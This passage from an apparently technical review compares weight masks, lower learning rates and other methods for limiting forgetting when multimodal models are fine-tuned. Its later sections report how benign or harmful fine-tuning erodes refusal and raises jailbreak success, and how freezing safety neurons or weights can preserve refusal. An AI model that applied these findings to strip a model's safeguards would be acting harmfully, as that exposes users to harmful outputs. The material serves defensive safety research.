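Huang and colleagues designed SPIDER on the assumption that weights differ in their importance to old and new tasks, and the comparisons with random masks suggest that scores can identify some of the weights that matter. But a scored mask could beat a random one and still do no better than full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. In the four-weight example, the low-curvature mask caused less forgetting than a lower learning rate for the same gain, so a mask can do better if its scores are accurate enough. The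 masking studies compared their masks with full fine-tuning at only one learning rate for each model, so we can't tell from them whether a lower rate would have done as well.

### A tenth of the learning rate

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, varied the learning rate directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions that ask for the class of an ImageNet photograph and offer four labels. To make the wrong labels tempting, they drew three at random from the five incorrect labels that CLIP matched best to the photograph. They trained for one pass through the data, about 80,000 steps of 16 examples each.

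They then tested the model on every combination of familiar and new questions with familiar and unfamiliar images.

| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (the class of the image) | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | Flowers, cars and the objects in Caltech101 |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA, which asks for facts about the object, such as a species' habitat | MMMU and VMCBench, two broad collections of illustrated questions |

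All of these tests are multiple choice, and the prompts for the classification questions included an instruction to output a single letter. This makes the results less sensitive to the answer-format problem that distorted many of the earlier scores.

The next table shows accuracy on the ImageNet questions and the change from the original model on both kinds of test with unfamiliar images. Accuracy on the ImageNet questions was 80.11% before training. "Decoder, full" means every decoder weight could change while the image encoder and connector stayed frozen.

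| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet questions | Familiar question, unfamiliar images | New questions, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, full | 0.00001 | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Decoder, full | 0.000001 | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Decoder, LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Image encoder | 0.00001 | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Image encoder | 0.000001 | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
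| Connector | 0.00001 | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Connector | 0.000001 | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The original paper labels the fourth column as new questions about familiar images, which appears to be a mistake. The column shows a gain of 1.06 points for the decoder at the lower learning rate. This matches a rise from 86.80% to 87.87% that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for the familiar question with unfamiliar images. On ImageWikiQA, their only test of new questions about familiar images, the same model lost more than 10 points.

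At the higher learning rate, the model's average accuracy on new questions about unfamiliar images fell from 61.8% to about 28%, close to chance for four options. Cutting the rate to a tenth removed about 95% of that drop, leaving only 1.5 points that a mask could prevent. It also lowered accuracy on the ImageNet questions by 0.19 points.

The result held up fairly well for other models and tasks. At the lower rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nothing on new questions about unfamiliar images. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.7 points, but it also had much more to learn, and its accuracy on the ImageNet questions rose from 65.5% to 91.4%. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to identify white blood cells in microscope images, its accuracy rose from 18% to 84%, while its average on the same broad tests fell by only 0.6 points. Training on open-ended pathology questions did slightly more harm, lowering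 the MMMU score from 48.4% to 45.0%.

A low learning rate might be too slow for the short training runs common in masking studies. Li and colleagues tested this with 2.5% of the ImageNet data, about 32,000 examples. Accuracy reached 87.0% at the lower rate and 87.5% at the higher one.

These results make the baselines in the masking studies look weak. Those studies trained the decoder at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and most used a higher rate than the one that damaged Qwen so badly. Rates don't transfer exactly between models and batch sizes, so 0.000001 might not suit NVILA, or LLaVA on captions. But Li and colleagues preserved most prior abilities while training on about 1.3 million examples, compared with 50,000 in a run by Hwang and colleagues, so a short run can't explain why those abilities survived.

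### A habit that smaller steps did not prevent

Accuracy on ImageWikiQA fell from 53.35% to 42.95% even at the lower learning rate, and it also fell with LoRA. The dataset's pictures look like the training pictures, but the questions are different. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to name the class of any ImageNet photograph, regardless of the question.

To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object's class. For example, if a question asks where the bird in a photograph lives, one option is now the name of its species, which plainly doesn't answer the question. This change lowered the original model's accuracy from 53.25% to 42.05%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 42.95% to 5.55%, far below chance, because it kept choosing the class name.

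The test is strong evidence that the model habitually ignores the question, but weaker evidence about what caused the original 10-point drop, because the ordinary questions don't offer the class name as a wrong option. The habit could still lower scores on those questions, for example by drawing the model towards the option most closely associated with the name. Some loss of knowledge could also contribute to the drop.

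Li and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by mixing other data into the training set. Adding flower classification barely helped, since its questions are the same kind as the ImageNet ones. Adding OCR-VQA helped more, and LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions about pictures, helped most. When LLaVA-665K made up half of the training examples, ImageWikiQA accuracy recovered strongly and accuracy on the ImageNet questions stayed within about a point. The added pictures did not need to resemble ImageNet, so the benefit seems to come from variety in the questions.

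They did not test a mask on this problem. The shortcut lowers the training loss whichever weights can change, so a mask may not prevent it. But AWARe preserved nearly all of LLaVA's short-answer scores after training on multiple-choice questions about diagrams, which suggests that freezing the right rows can suppress some answering habits.

### Five subjects in turn

Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance, one after another. Full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.000001 and no examples from earlier subjects raised the average across the five from 34.9% to 66.9%. A simple LoRA procedure, which trains a new adapter for each subject and merges it into the model, reached 65.1%. The best specialised method reached 50.6%, also without earlier examples. When methods could store 20 examples from each subject, the best specialised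 method and full fine-tuning both reached about 67%.

When no examples are stored, the gap probably overstates the advantage of simple training. Li and colleagues took the rival methods' results from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so they did not run a new search for a gentler learning rate for those methods. They also changed the script that scores the science answers.

None of the rivals was a weight mask. Liao and colleagues ran AWARe's five-subject test separately, and its tasks and marking may differ.

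### Choosing settings for retention

A lower learning rate often slightly reduces the score on the new task, so a developer who looks only at new-task scores may never choose it. For example, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained the text model Qwen2.5-7B to select and fill in software tool calls, using two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more on six tests of prior abilities.

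In their main experiments, the new tasks were chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, which makes 21 combinations, and ran every combination with three random seeds. They measured prior abilities in nine categories, ranging from coding to commonsense reasoning. Then they compared two rules for choosing among the runs with the usual practice of taking the highest new-task score:

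- The joint rule chooses the run with the largest value of new-task gain minus prior-ability loss.
- The capped rule sets a limit on the loss, such as 3 points, and chooses the run with the largest gain among those within the limit.

Each cell in the middle two columns gives the gain on the new task, followed by the loss of prior ability.

| New task | Highest new-task score | Joint rule | Gain with a cap of 3 points |
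|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36.8 / 8.5 | 34.6 / 1.4 | 35.6 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 |

In chemistry, the last 2.2 points of gain came with a loss of 7.1 points of prior ability. The bar exam is an exception to the general finding, because no combination of learning rate and batch size taught the model much without substantial forgetting. Self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that is given the correct answer, did better. Within the 3-point cap, it gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Tuning the learning rate is therefore not always enough, and a task like the bar exam would be a good place to test whether masks help.

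Most of the forgetting appeared in tests with free-form answers. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8. The usual multimodal tests of prior abilities require only short answers, so they may miss some of the forgetting, with or without a mask.

### The same rules applied to masks

Both rules can be used to choose an update ratio as easily as a learning rate. The results below come from applying them to Hwang and colleagues' runs on all 28 layers of NVILA-Lite-2B, with ImageNet-R as the new task.

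| Weights updated | Gain on ImageNet-R | Loss of prior ability | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored tenth | 68.3 | 5.7 | 62.6 |
| Random tenth | 68.5 | 7.8 | 60.7 |
| Scored quarter | 69.5 | 9.3 | 60.2 |
| Scored half | 70.0 | 14.8 | 55.2 |
| All | 70.1 | 48.5 | 21.6 |

The joint rule selects the mask that updates the tenth of parameters chosen by score. Selecting by ImageNet-R accuracy alone would lead to an update ratio of 0.75 or 0.9, where the most accurate masks lost between 37 and 42 points of prior ability. Masks, too, therefore need to be selected with retention in mind. If the loss of prior ability were capped at 3 points, none of these runs would qualify.

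Training only the tenth of parameters chosen by score beats full fine-tuning by 41 points on the joint measure, but only at a learning rate of 0.00002. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would match it if it reached 86% on ImageNet-R and lost 1.2 points of prior ability. Li and colleagues' results make that plausible, though they come from a different model and task.

AWARe does well under both rules. Of the shares of frozen rows that Liao and colleagues tried on IconQA, the usual 30% has the highest gain minus loss, with a gain of 63.7 points and a loss of 1.0. It is also the choice when loss is capped at 3 points. That study also ran full fine-tuning at only one learning rate, 0.00002.

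The joint rule, like the H-score, works badly with caption scores. The capped rule avoids this problem because it does not combine gain and loss into one number.

Work on LoRA shows how retuning the learning rate can change such a comparison. An earlier study found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method uses the learning rate that is best for the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduces that result under the same conditions, but reports that when the learning rate varies, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning always beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

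### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, appears to offer independent support for masks. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published text models before and after this training. Without a mask, it had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers changed 85% to 94%. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that this might be because it changes fewer weights.

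The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in similar proportions. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the original model with a mask that let only those weights change. The resulting model was almost the same as the one trained without the mask, and it averaged 72.2 on mathematics problems, compared with 69.8. But they needed a full run first to find out which weights would change, and these tests measured reasoning, not forgetting.

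Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding cancels a step of 0.000001. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main control on how many weights change. In its tests, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so the rates that work are low enough that rounding hides most changes. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that a larger share of updates survives rounding at higher learning rates, while updates in a 32-bit format can change every weight.

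Even with a test that allows for the spacing of bfloat16 values, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that 36% to 92% of weights stay the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

A low learning rate in bfloat16 thus acts as an accidental mask. Large weights are more likely to stay fixed because the gaps between values are wider for them. If this mask protected prior abilities, removing it should increase forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) removed it by repeating the training in a 32-bit format. The sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. Freezing weights through rounding had apparently added no protection, though those weights would have moved very little anyway. A deliberate mask at a high learning rate could still matter because it blocks much larger changes.

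### Data and output shift as explanations

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's outputs. They measure this shift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to answers on the new task. Their proposal resembles the output-shift account of the counting experiments but applies to every kind of answer, not only numbers.

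One experiment compared possible predictors of forgetting. A small network was first trained to classify digits as odd or even and to recognise pictures of clothing. It was then trained further on the digits alone, to measure how much of the clothing task it forgot. For each predictor, the table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explained.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
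|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model on the new task | 96% |
| Size of the weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Total size of the weight changes | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted measure is close to the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, with the Fisher information computed on inputs from the old task. It explained forgetting better than the unweighted total did, which fits the idea that some weights matter more than others, but it left much of the forgetting unexplained. This weakens the claim that forgetting depends only on which weights change. Joshi and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in overall weight change between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it.

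Output shift predicts forgetting less reliably in large models. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation.

The source of the training data may explain both the small shift and the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of a model on its own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas a preference-training method that used data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged.

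Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested the role of data on a multimodal model. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to work out the original order, a task it could not do before. For ordinary fine-tuning, they used bare answers, answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, or correct answers with reasoning from a copy of the model that had already learned the puzzles by reinforcement learning.

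| Training | Puzzles solved | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Documents (DocVQA) | College-level questions (MMMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| Bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| Reasoning from the model's copy | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |

The three ordinary fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate and batch size, so the large differences between them come from the data and the number of steps each needed. Much of the loss in locating objects came from a change in output format. Puzzle answers are lists of numbers, and after training on bare answers, the model often output such a list where the test required labelled coordinates.

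The comparison with reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues ran it at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate for ordinary fine-tuning, and added a penalty on output shift. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore have the same cause as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Joshi and colleagues show that training on the model's own output isn't always necessary to prevent forgetting. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on supplied answers to MMLU questions at a high learning rate, it gained 9.3 points and lost 33.0 on prior abilities. A lower rate and smaller batches raised the gain to 12.1 points with no loss, about as good as reinforcement learning. With a 1-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning still did better, gaining 8.7 points and losing 0.1, while ordinary fine-tuning with a lower rate and smaller batches gained 6.2 and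 lost 2.7.

### What a mask could still offer

The best argument for masks is that they may make a poorly chosen learning rate less harmful. On NVILA, updating only a tenth of the weights, selected by score, preserved most prior abilities at a learning rate that severely damaged them under full fine-tuning. The same ratio did best in Hwang and colleagues' other sweeps. A developer who can do only one run, or has no good tests of prior abilities, might reasonably prefer a fixed small mask to a guess at the learning rate.

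Retention-aware tuning needs such tests because Joshi and colleagues also found no warning sign in the training loss. They found that testing three of the nine categories of prior ability was enough to choose the same settings as testing all nine, and they used a simple search that tried 4 combinations instead of 21. Measured by gain minus loss, the search found the best setting for chemistry and tool use and came within 2.7 points of the best on the bar exam.

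However, masks have their own settings. Xu and Zhang found that sparser masks need higher learning rates, so the right rate may depend on the update ratio.

Defenders of masks also note that they still work when training reaches the early decoder layers, where merging methods fail. But Li and colleagues trained every layer of Qwen's decoder at the lower learning rate with little forgetting on unfamiliar images, so training the early layers doesn't by itself require a mask.

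Model-Dowser needs no data from old tasks, but full fine-tuning at a low learning rate doesn't either, at least during training. The clearest advantage would be over mixed-data training, which needs a varied set of extra examples, but only if a mask could also prevent the habit seen on ImageWikiQA.

None of these studies compares masks on a multimodal model's ordinary weights with full fine-tuning after choosing settings for both that limit forgetting. The closest result comes from text models with added memory layers. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tried a range of learning rates for both full fine-tuning and its sparse method, and also varied the number of memory entries the sparse method updated. The sparse method learned more and forgot less. Choosing entries by raw use alone, instead of by the paper's rule, led to similar learning but more forgetting.

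That result may not carry over to masks on existing weights. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, sparse training worked well when the memory layers were added to the model. When the layers replaced some of the original feed-forward blocks, the model gained only about one point on medical questions, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose by 26%.

The missing experiment is to train one multimodal model on the same layers and data with full fine-tuning, random masks and scored masks. Each method would get its own learning-rate search, with the same number of runs and the same limit on lost prior ability. The tests would include free-form answers and new questions about familiar images. If the model trained with scored masks still learned more within that limit, this would support the claim that freezing chosen weights does more than taking smaller steps. Measuring output shift in the same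 runs would help explain the result. If a model trained with a mask forgot less than a fully fine-tuned one at the same output shift, the mask would be protecting something that gentler training does not.

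## Safety behaviour under a small update budget

Developers usually train large multimodal models to refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are requests worded or illustrated to get around a refusal. Models learn this behaviour before fine-tuning, so a mask that limits forgetting might protect it too. But the benchmarks used for Model-Dowser, SPIDER and AWARe cover question answering, captioning and classification, and the comparisons for Model Tailor, Curvature-Guided Mixing and LoRASculpt use similar tasks. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

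Running a refusal benchmark on the models these groups have already trained would fill the gap without new training. For now, the evidence comes from fine-tuning without masks, from safety training that changes a few neurons, and from text-only models.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reviews several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards of text models. Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests among the nine categories in their learning-rate experiments, WildJailbreak for resistance to jailbreaks and WildGuardTest for refusal of harmful prompts. A judge model scores the responses, and higher scores are better. The table covers Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, at the settings chosen by the joint rule (gain minus loss).

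| Model and new task | Learning rate | Average of all nine | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | – | 61.9 | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| 7B, tool use | 0.00002 | 59.1 | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| 7B, chemistry | 0.00003 | 60.5 | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | 0.00005 | 51.9 | 10.7 | 65.2 |
| 14B, before fine-tuning | – | 66.1 | 32.8 | 79.8 |
| 14B, tool use | 0.00002 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 78.2 |
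| 14B, chemistry | 0.00003 | 64.8 | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| 14B, bar exam | 0.00004 | 60.8 | 15.2 | 73.5 |

For both models, safety dropped most at the highest learning rate. But that rate was used for the bar exam, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the rate from that of the task. The full sweep doesn't either, because it includes safety only in the average for free-form tests, which also cover coding, mathematics and following instructions.

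Resistance to jailbreaks fell much more than the overall average. After chemistry training, the larger model lost only 1.3 points on average, well within a 3-point cap, but its WildJailbreak score fell by about a quarter. After bar-exam training, that score more than halved. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 78.9 to 78.7, so a developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the change.

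Training the model on its own answers (self-distillation) did not reliably help. Self-distillation scored lower on WildJailbreak than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons. In one of these, chemistry on the smaller model, it scored 13.4 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 18.0, with the same learning rate and batch size.

In the same experiments, scores in most of the nine categories rose and fell together across settings, so a setting that preserves mathematics will often preserve refusal better too. A mask that reduces forgetting in general might also help preserve refusal, though Joshi and colleagues did not use masks. WildGuardTest was one of the three categories they found sufficient for choosing settings, so including a refusal test in a small suite need not add much work.

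### Models that take in sound or pictures

The closest multimodal evidence on fine-tuning with harmless data comes from audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models, four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the jailbreak success rate from below 10% to as much as 87%. The 87% figure came from a selected subset of the harmless data, so a typical dataset would probably raise the rate less.

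In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B with LoRA on intentionally harmful data, which paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped replies. They then asked the model 250 ordinary questions about unrelated pictures and gave it 150 text-only prompts. A judge model scored the worst of three answers to each from 0 to 100, where higher means more harmful.

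Before fine-tuning, the average harm score on the picture questions was 1.4. With a rank-8 adapter it rose to 39.1, while the text-only score was 1.2, so a text-only check would have missed the problem. With a rank-128 adapter, the scores were 70.7 on picture questions and 41.2 on text alone. The rank-8 adapter has a sixteenth as many trainable parameters as the rank-128 adapter but produced more than half as much harm on picture questions.

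Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. They give the same figure, with the same margin of error, for the rank-8 adapter, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

Narrow fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject made the rank-128 model safer, lowering its score from 70.7 to 40.8. However, these examples came from a safety dataset, and neither the audio nor the image experiments measured how much safety a model loses by learning to caption photographs or read diagrams.

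### How much a few neurons can change

A small update budget can still produce a large change in behaviour. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) made three multimodal models safer by training about 0.03% of their parameters. They selected neurons in the feed-forward blocks that were important on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Each neuron had to meet this test for both harmful pictures and harmful text, and in English and at least one other language. They then trained only these neurons, using English examples of safe responses.

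The table gives attack success, the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge model did not mark the response as safe. The first figure in each cell is for requests where the harm was mainly in the picture, and the second is for those where it was mainly in the text.

| Parameters trained | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.08 / 29.30 | 23.61 / 16.21 | 30.71 / 19.57 |
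| All | 8.06 / 6.91 | 13.49 / 7.11 | 17.66 / 9.26 |
| 0.03%, random neurons | 17.74 / 14.53 | 12.42 / 8.98 | 19.29 / 12.42 |
| 0.03%, safety neurons | 4.92 / 5.63 | 5.71 / 2.89 | 10.04 / 6.91 |

Training only the safety neurons worked better than training all of the model's parameters. Training randomly chosen neurons still removed 37% to 50% of the unsafe responses, so much of the improvement did not depend on identifying the safety neurons.

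Two details make the update larger than the 0.03% budget suggests. First, the learning rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0021, which is 25 to 105 times the rate Hwang and colleagues used for Model-Dowser, and such large steps can change a few weights substantially. The methods were compared under matched settings, and if those included the learning rate, full training was probably at a disadvantage. Second, the 0.03% counts only the trainable numbers in a masked LoRA adapter. Merging that adapter changes the whole row of weights for each selected neuron, so the update ratio in the merged matrices is higher. It can't exceed 0.1, because the method selects only from the top tenth of neurons in each layer, but 0.1 is also Model-Dowser's usual ratio.

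An earlier paper from the same group, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, April 2026), found a smaller advantage for choosing safety neurons over random ones. The group trained on examples in all ten languages of their benchmark instead of English alone. On Qwen, updating safety neurons lowered attack success to 6.19 for harmful pictures and 5.47 for harmful text, while updating equally many random neurons lowered it to 7.66 and 7.34. Random selection gave about 94% of the benefit for pictures and 87% for text, compared with just over half on the same model in the later, English-only experiment. The choice of neurons may matter more when the training has to carry over to languages it did not include.

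General benchmarks can miss such changes. In the English-only experiment, Gemma's MMMU score rose slightly, from 38.0 to 39.8, but the number of harmless questions it refused rose from 4 to 20 out of 218. Full training raised that number to 19, so the small budget did not prevent the extra refusals. To check what the safety neurons do, Shi and colleagues also disabled them in Qwen. Unsafe responses became much more common, while the MMMU score changed by only 0.2 points. A masked model could likewise keep its question-answering scores while losing much of its ability to refuse.

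If training so few weights can improve safety, it can also worsen it. To a first approximation, reversing a small change that lowers the loss on safety examples would raise that loss by the same amount. Ordinary fine-tuning may not push the weights in that direction, however. Shi and colleagues trained on examples of safe behaviour, whereas captions don't teach refusal, so any effect they have on it is accidental. Shi and colleagues' results therefore give reason to doubt that a small mask must be safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous.

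### Freezing the weights that refusal needs

One way to preserve safety behaviour during fine-tuning is to score weights on safety data and freeze the highest-scoring ones. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, using a safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a text model. They averaged attack success over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

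| Weights frozen | Update ratio | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 53.84 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 33.95 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 21.44 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 18.43 |

Freezing the first tenth of the weights helped most, and going from 30% to 50% added little. With half the weights frozen, nearly a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. The comparison does not include random masks, so some of the improvement may come simply from training fewer weights.

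Kim and colleagues argue that freezing individual weights protects safety only partly, because safety depends on combinations of weights. Suppose a neuron has two weights, and both of its inputs are 3 on harmful requests. If fine-tuning raises each weight by 0.1, the neuron's output on those requests shifts by 0.6. If one weight is frozen, the output still shifts by 0.3. Fixing the sum of the two weights would prevent any shift, while still letting training raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount.

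Their method, WSR-Tune, finds such combinations automatically:

1. Run harmful requests paired with safe refusals through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix.
2. Find the main directions along which those inputs vary, using singular value decomposition.
3. Rewrite the matrix so that each number in it is a coefficient for one of these directions.
4. Score each coefficient by the size of its gradient on the safety examples, and freeze the top share.

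With 10% of the coefficients frozen, attack success was 14.67, lower than with half of the ordinary weights frozen.

WSR-Tune's advantage looks smaller in a second experiment, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school mathematics. Attack success was 20.8 after full fine-tuning, 9.2 with an ordinary safety mask and 6.9 with WSR-Tune. The ordinary mask therefore achieved about 84% of WSR-Tune's reduction in attack success, and it scored 1.4 points higher on the mathematics. WSR-Tune also worked about as well with 1% of the coefficients frozen as with 10%. Perhaps a few coefficients account for most of the safety behaviour. Alternatively, part of the benefit may arise because Adam takes different steps when the matrix is written in other coordinates. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation does not include one.

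In the same paper, SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes whole safety neurons, left attack success higher than ordinary fine-tuning did on all six models in the main comparisons (37.6% versus 3.6% on Qwen-2.5-7B). Kim and colleagues developed a rival method and chose a separate learning rate for each method they compared, so SN-Tune's poor results may not be due to the freezing itself. Freezing could in principle be the cause, though, because when two weights partly cancel each other's effects, freezing one can increase the damage.

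The measure may also exaggerate some of these differences because it counts an attack as successful whenever the response does not begin with a standard refusal phrase. A model that has just learned mathematics might answer a harmful request with irrelevant calculations, and this would count as a successful attack. WSR-Tune's overall advantage persisted when a judge model evaluated the responses instead.

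### Whether safety has weights of its own

Freezing safety-related parameters may not reliably preserve safety behaviour during fine-tuning. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), freezing safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions preserved safety only in the mildest case, with ten training examples and more than half of those neurons frozen. One explanation given in the paper is that fine-tuning creates new routes that bypass the frozen neurons. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues found that freezing layers linked to refusal largely preserved refusal in Llama-3.1-8B when 5% of the tuning data was harmful, but not when 15% was.

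*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) is more favourable, stating that freezing safety parameters preserves a model's baseline safety but limits how well the model can adapt. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. Freezing may be enough to protect against the side effects of ordinary data but still fail when the data teaches harmful answers.

The experiments of Shi and colleagues suggest that safety partly relies on weights that other abilities don't use, since disabling the safety neurons they identified harmed safety far more than general scores. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) takes the opposite view. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that the directions important for safety overlap substantially with those important for general usefulness.

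These findings are compatible, because a set of neurons can be necessary for refusal even if freezing them is not enough to preserve it. Refusal may fail when those neurons stop working, but it can also fail if training alters the inputs to a neuron that detects harmful requests or makes later layers stop responding to its output.

Safety may depend on how far the weights move as well as which ones move. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes earlier work on a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which random changes leave safety intact. Fine-tuning can move the model outside this region. This suggests that taking smaller steps and updating fewer weights could both help by keeping the model close to its starting point, even if nobody knows which weights refusal depends on. But random changes are a weak test of how fine-tuning affects safety, because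 fine-tuning moves weights in a consistent direction.

Two other approaches don't rely on a freeze alone. *NeST* (2026) repairs safety after the model has learned the new task, training only the safety neurons on safety data and leaving the other weights at their new values. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) spreads safety across more neurons, so that refusal depends less on any small group of them. Either could be combined with a mask designed to protect question answering.

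### Calibration without harmful requests

AWARe's picture questions and Model-Dowser's self-generated prompts are unlikely to call for a refusal, so both methods will tend to give low scores to the weights of neurons that activate mainly on harmful requests.

*One Anchor for All* selects as safety neurons those that rank in the top tenth of their layer on harmful inputs but not on harmless ones. A mask calibrated on the same harmless inputs, freezing the top tenth by the same score, would therefore freeze none of them. Model-Dowser may be more likely than a random mask to alter safety neurons, because it trains the weights with the lowest scores.

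Captioning data contains no harmful requests, so neurons involved in refusal may be idle on it. An idle neuron receives almost no gradient, and plain gradient steps would hardly change its weights. But Adam can turn tiny, steady gradients into nearly full-sized steps, as Han and colleagues found in output embeddings. It is not known whether this also happens to neurons involved in refusal.

AWARe may protect refusal partly by accident, because it keeps every feed-forward block frozen and Shi and colleagues found their safety neurons in those blocks. However, they did not search the attention blocks, and training attention changes the inputs to the frozen neurons. Methods that train only the later decoder layers lack this protection. In the April study, Shi and colleagues found that Qwen's safety neurons were most common in the middle-to-late layers.

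Adding a few harmful requests to the calibration set would not be enough if the method averages over all examples. Suppose a neuron has a normalised activation of 0.02 on ordinary questions and 0.6 on harmful requests. With 800 ordinary questions, its score is 0.02. Adding 8 harmful requests raises the score only to 0.026, while adding 200 raises it to 0.136. Scoring ordinary questions and harmful requests separately, and freezing the top neurons from both lists, would avoid this dilution.

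The harmful requests should also include pictures. In the April study, the safety neurons for harmful pictures and harmful text overlapped by about 70% to 80% within each language. Testing with text alone would therefore identify most of the neurons that respond to harmful pictures, but a mask based on it could still let fine-tuning change the rest.
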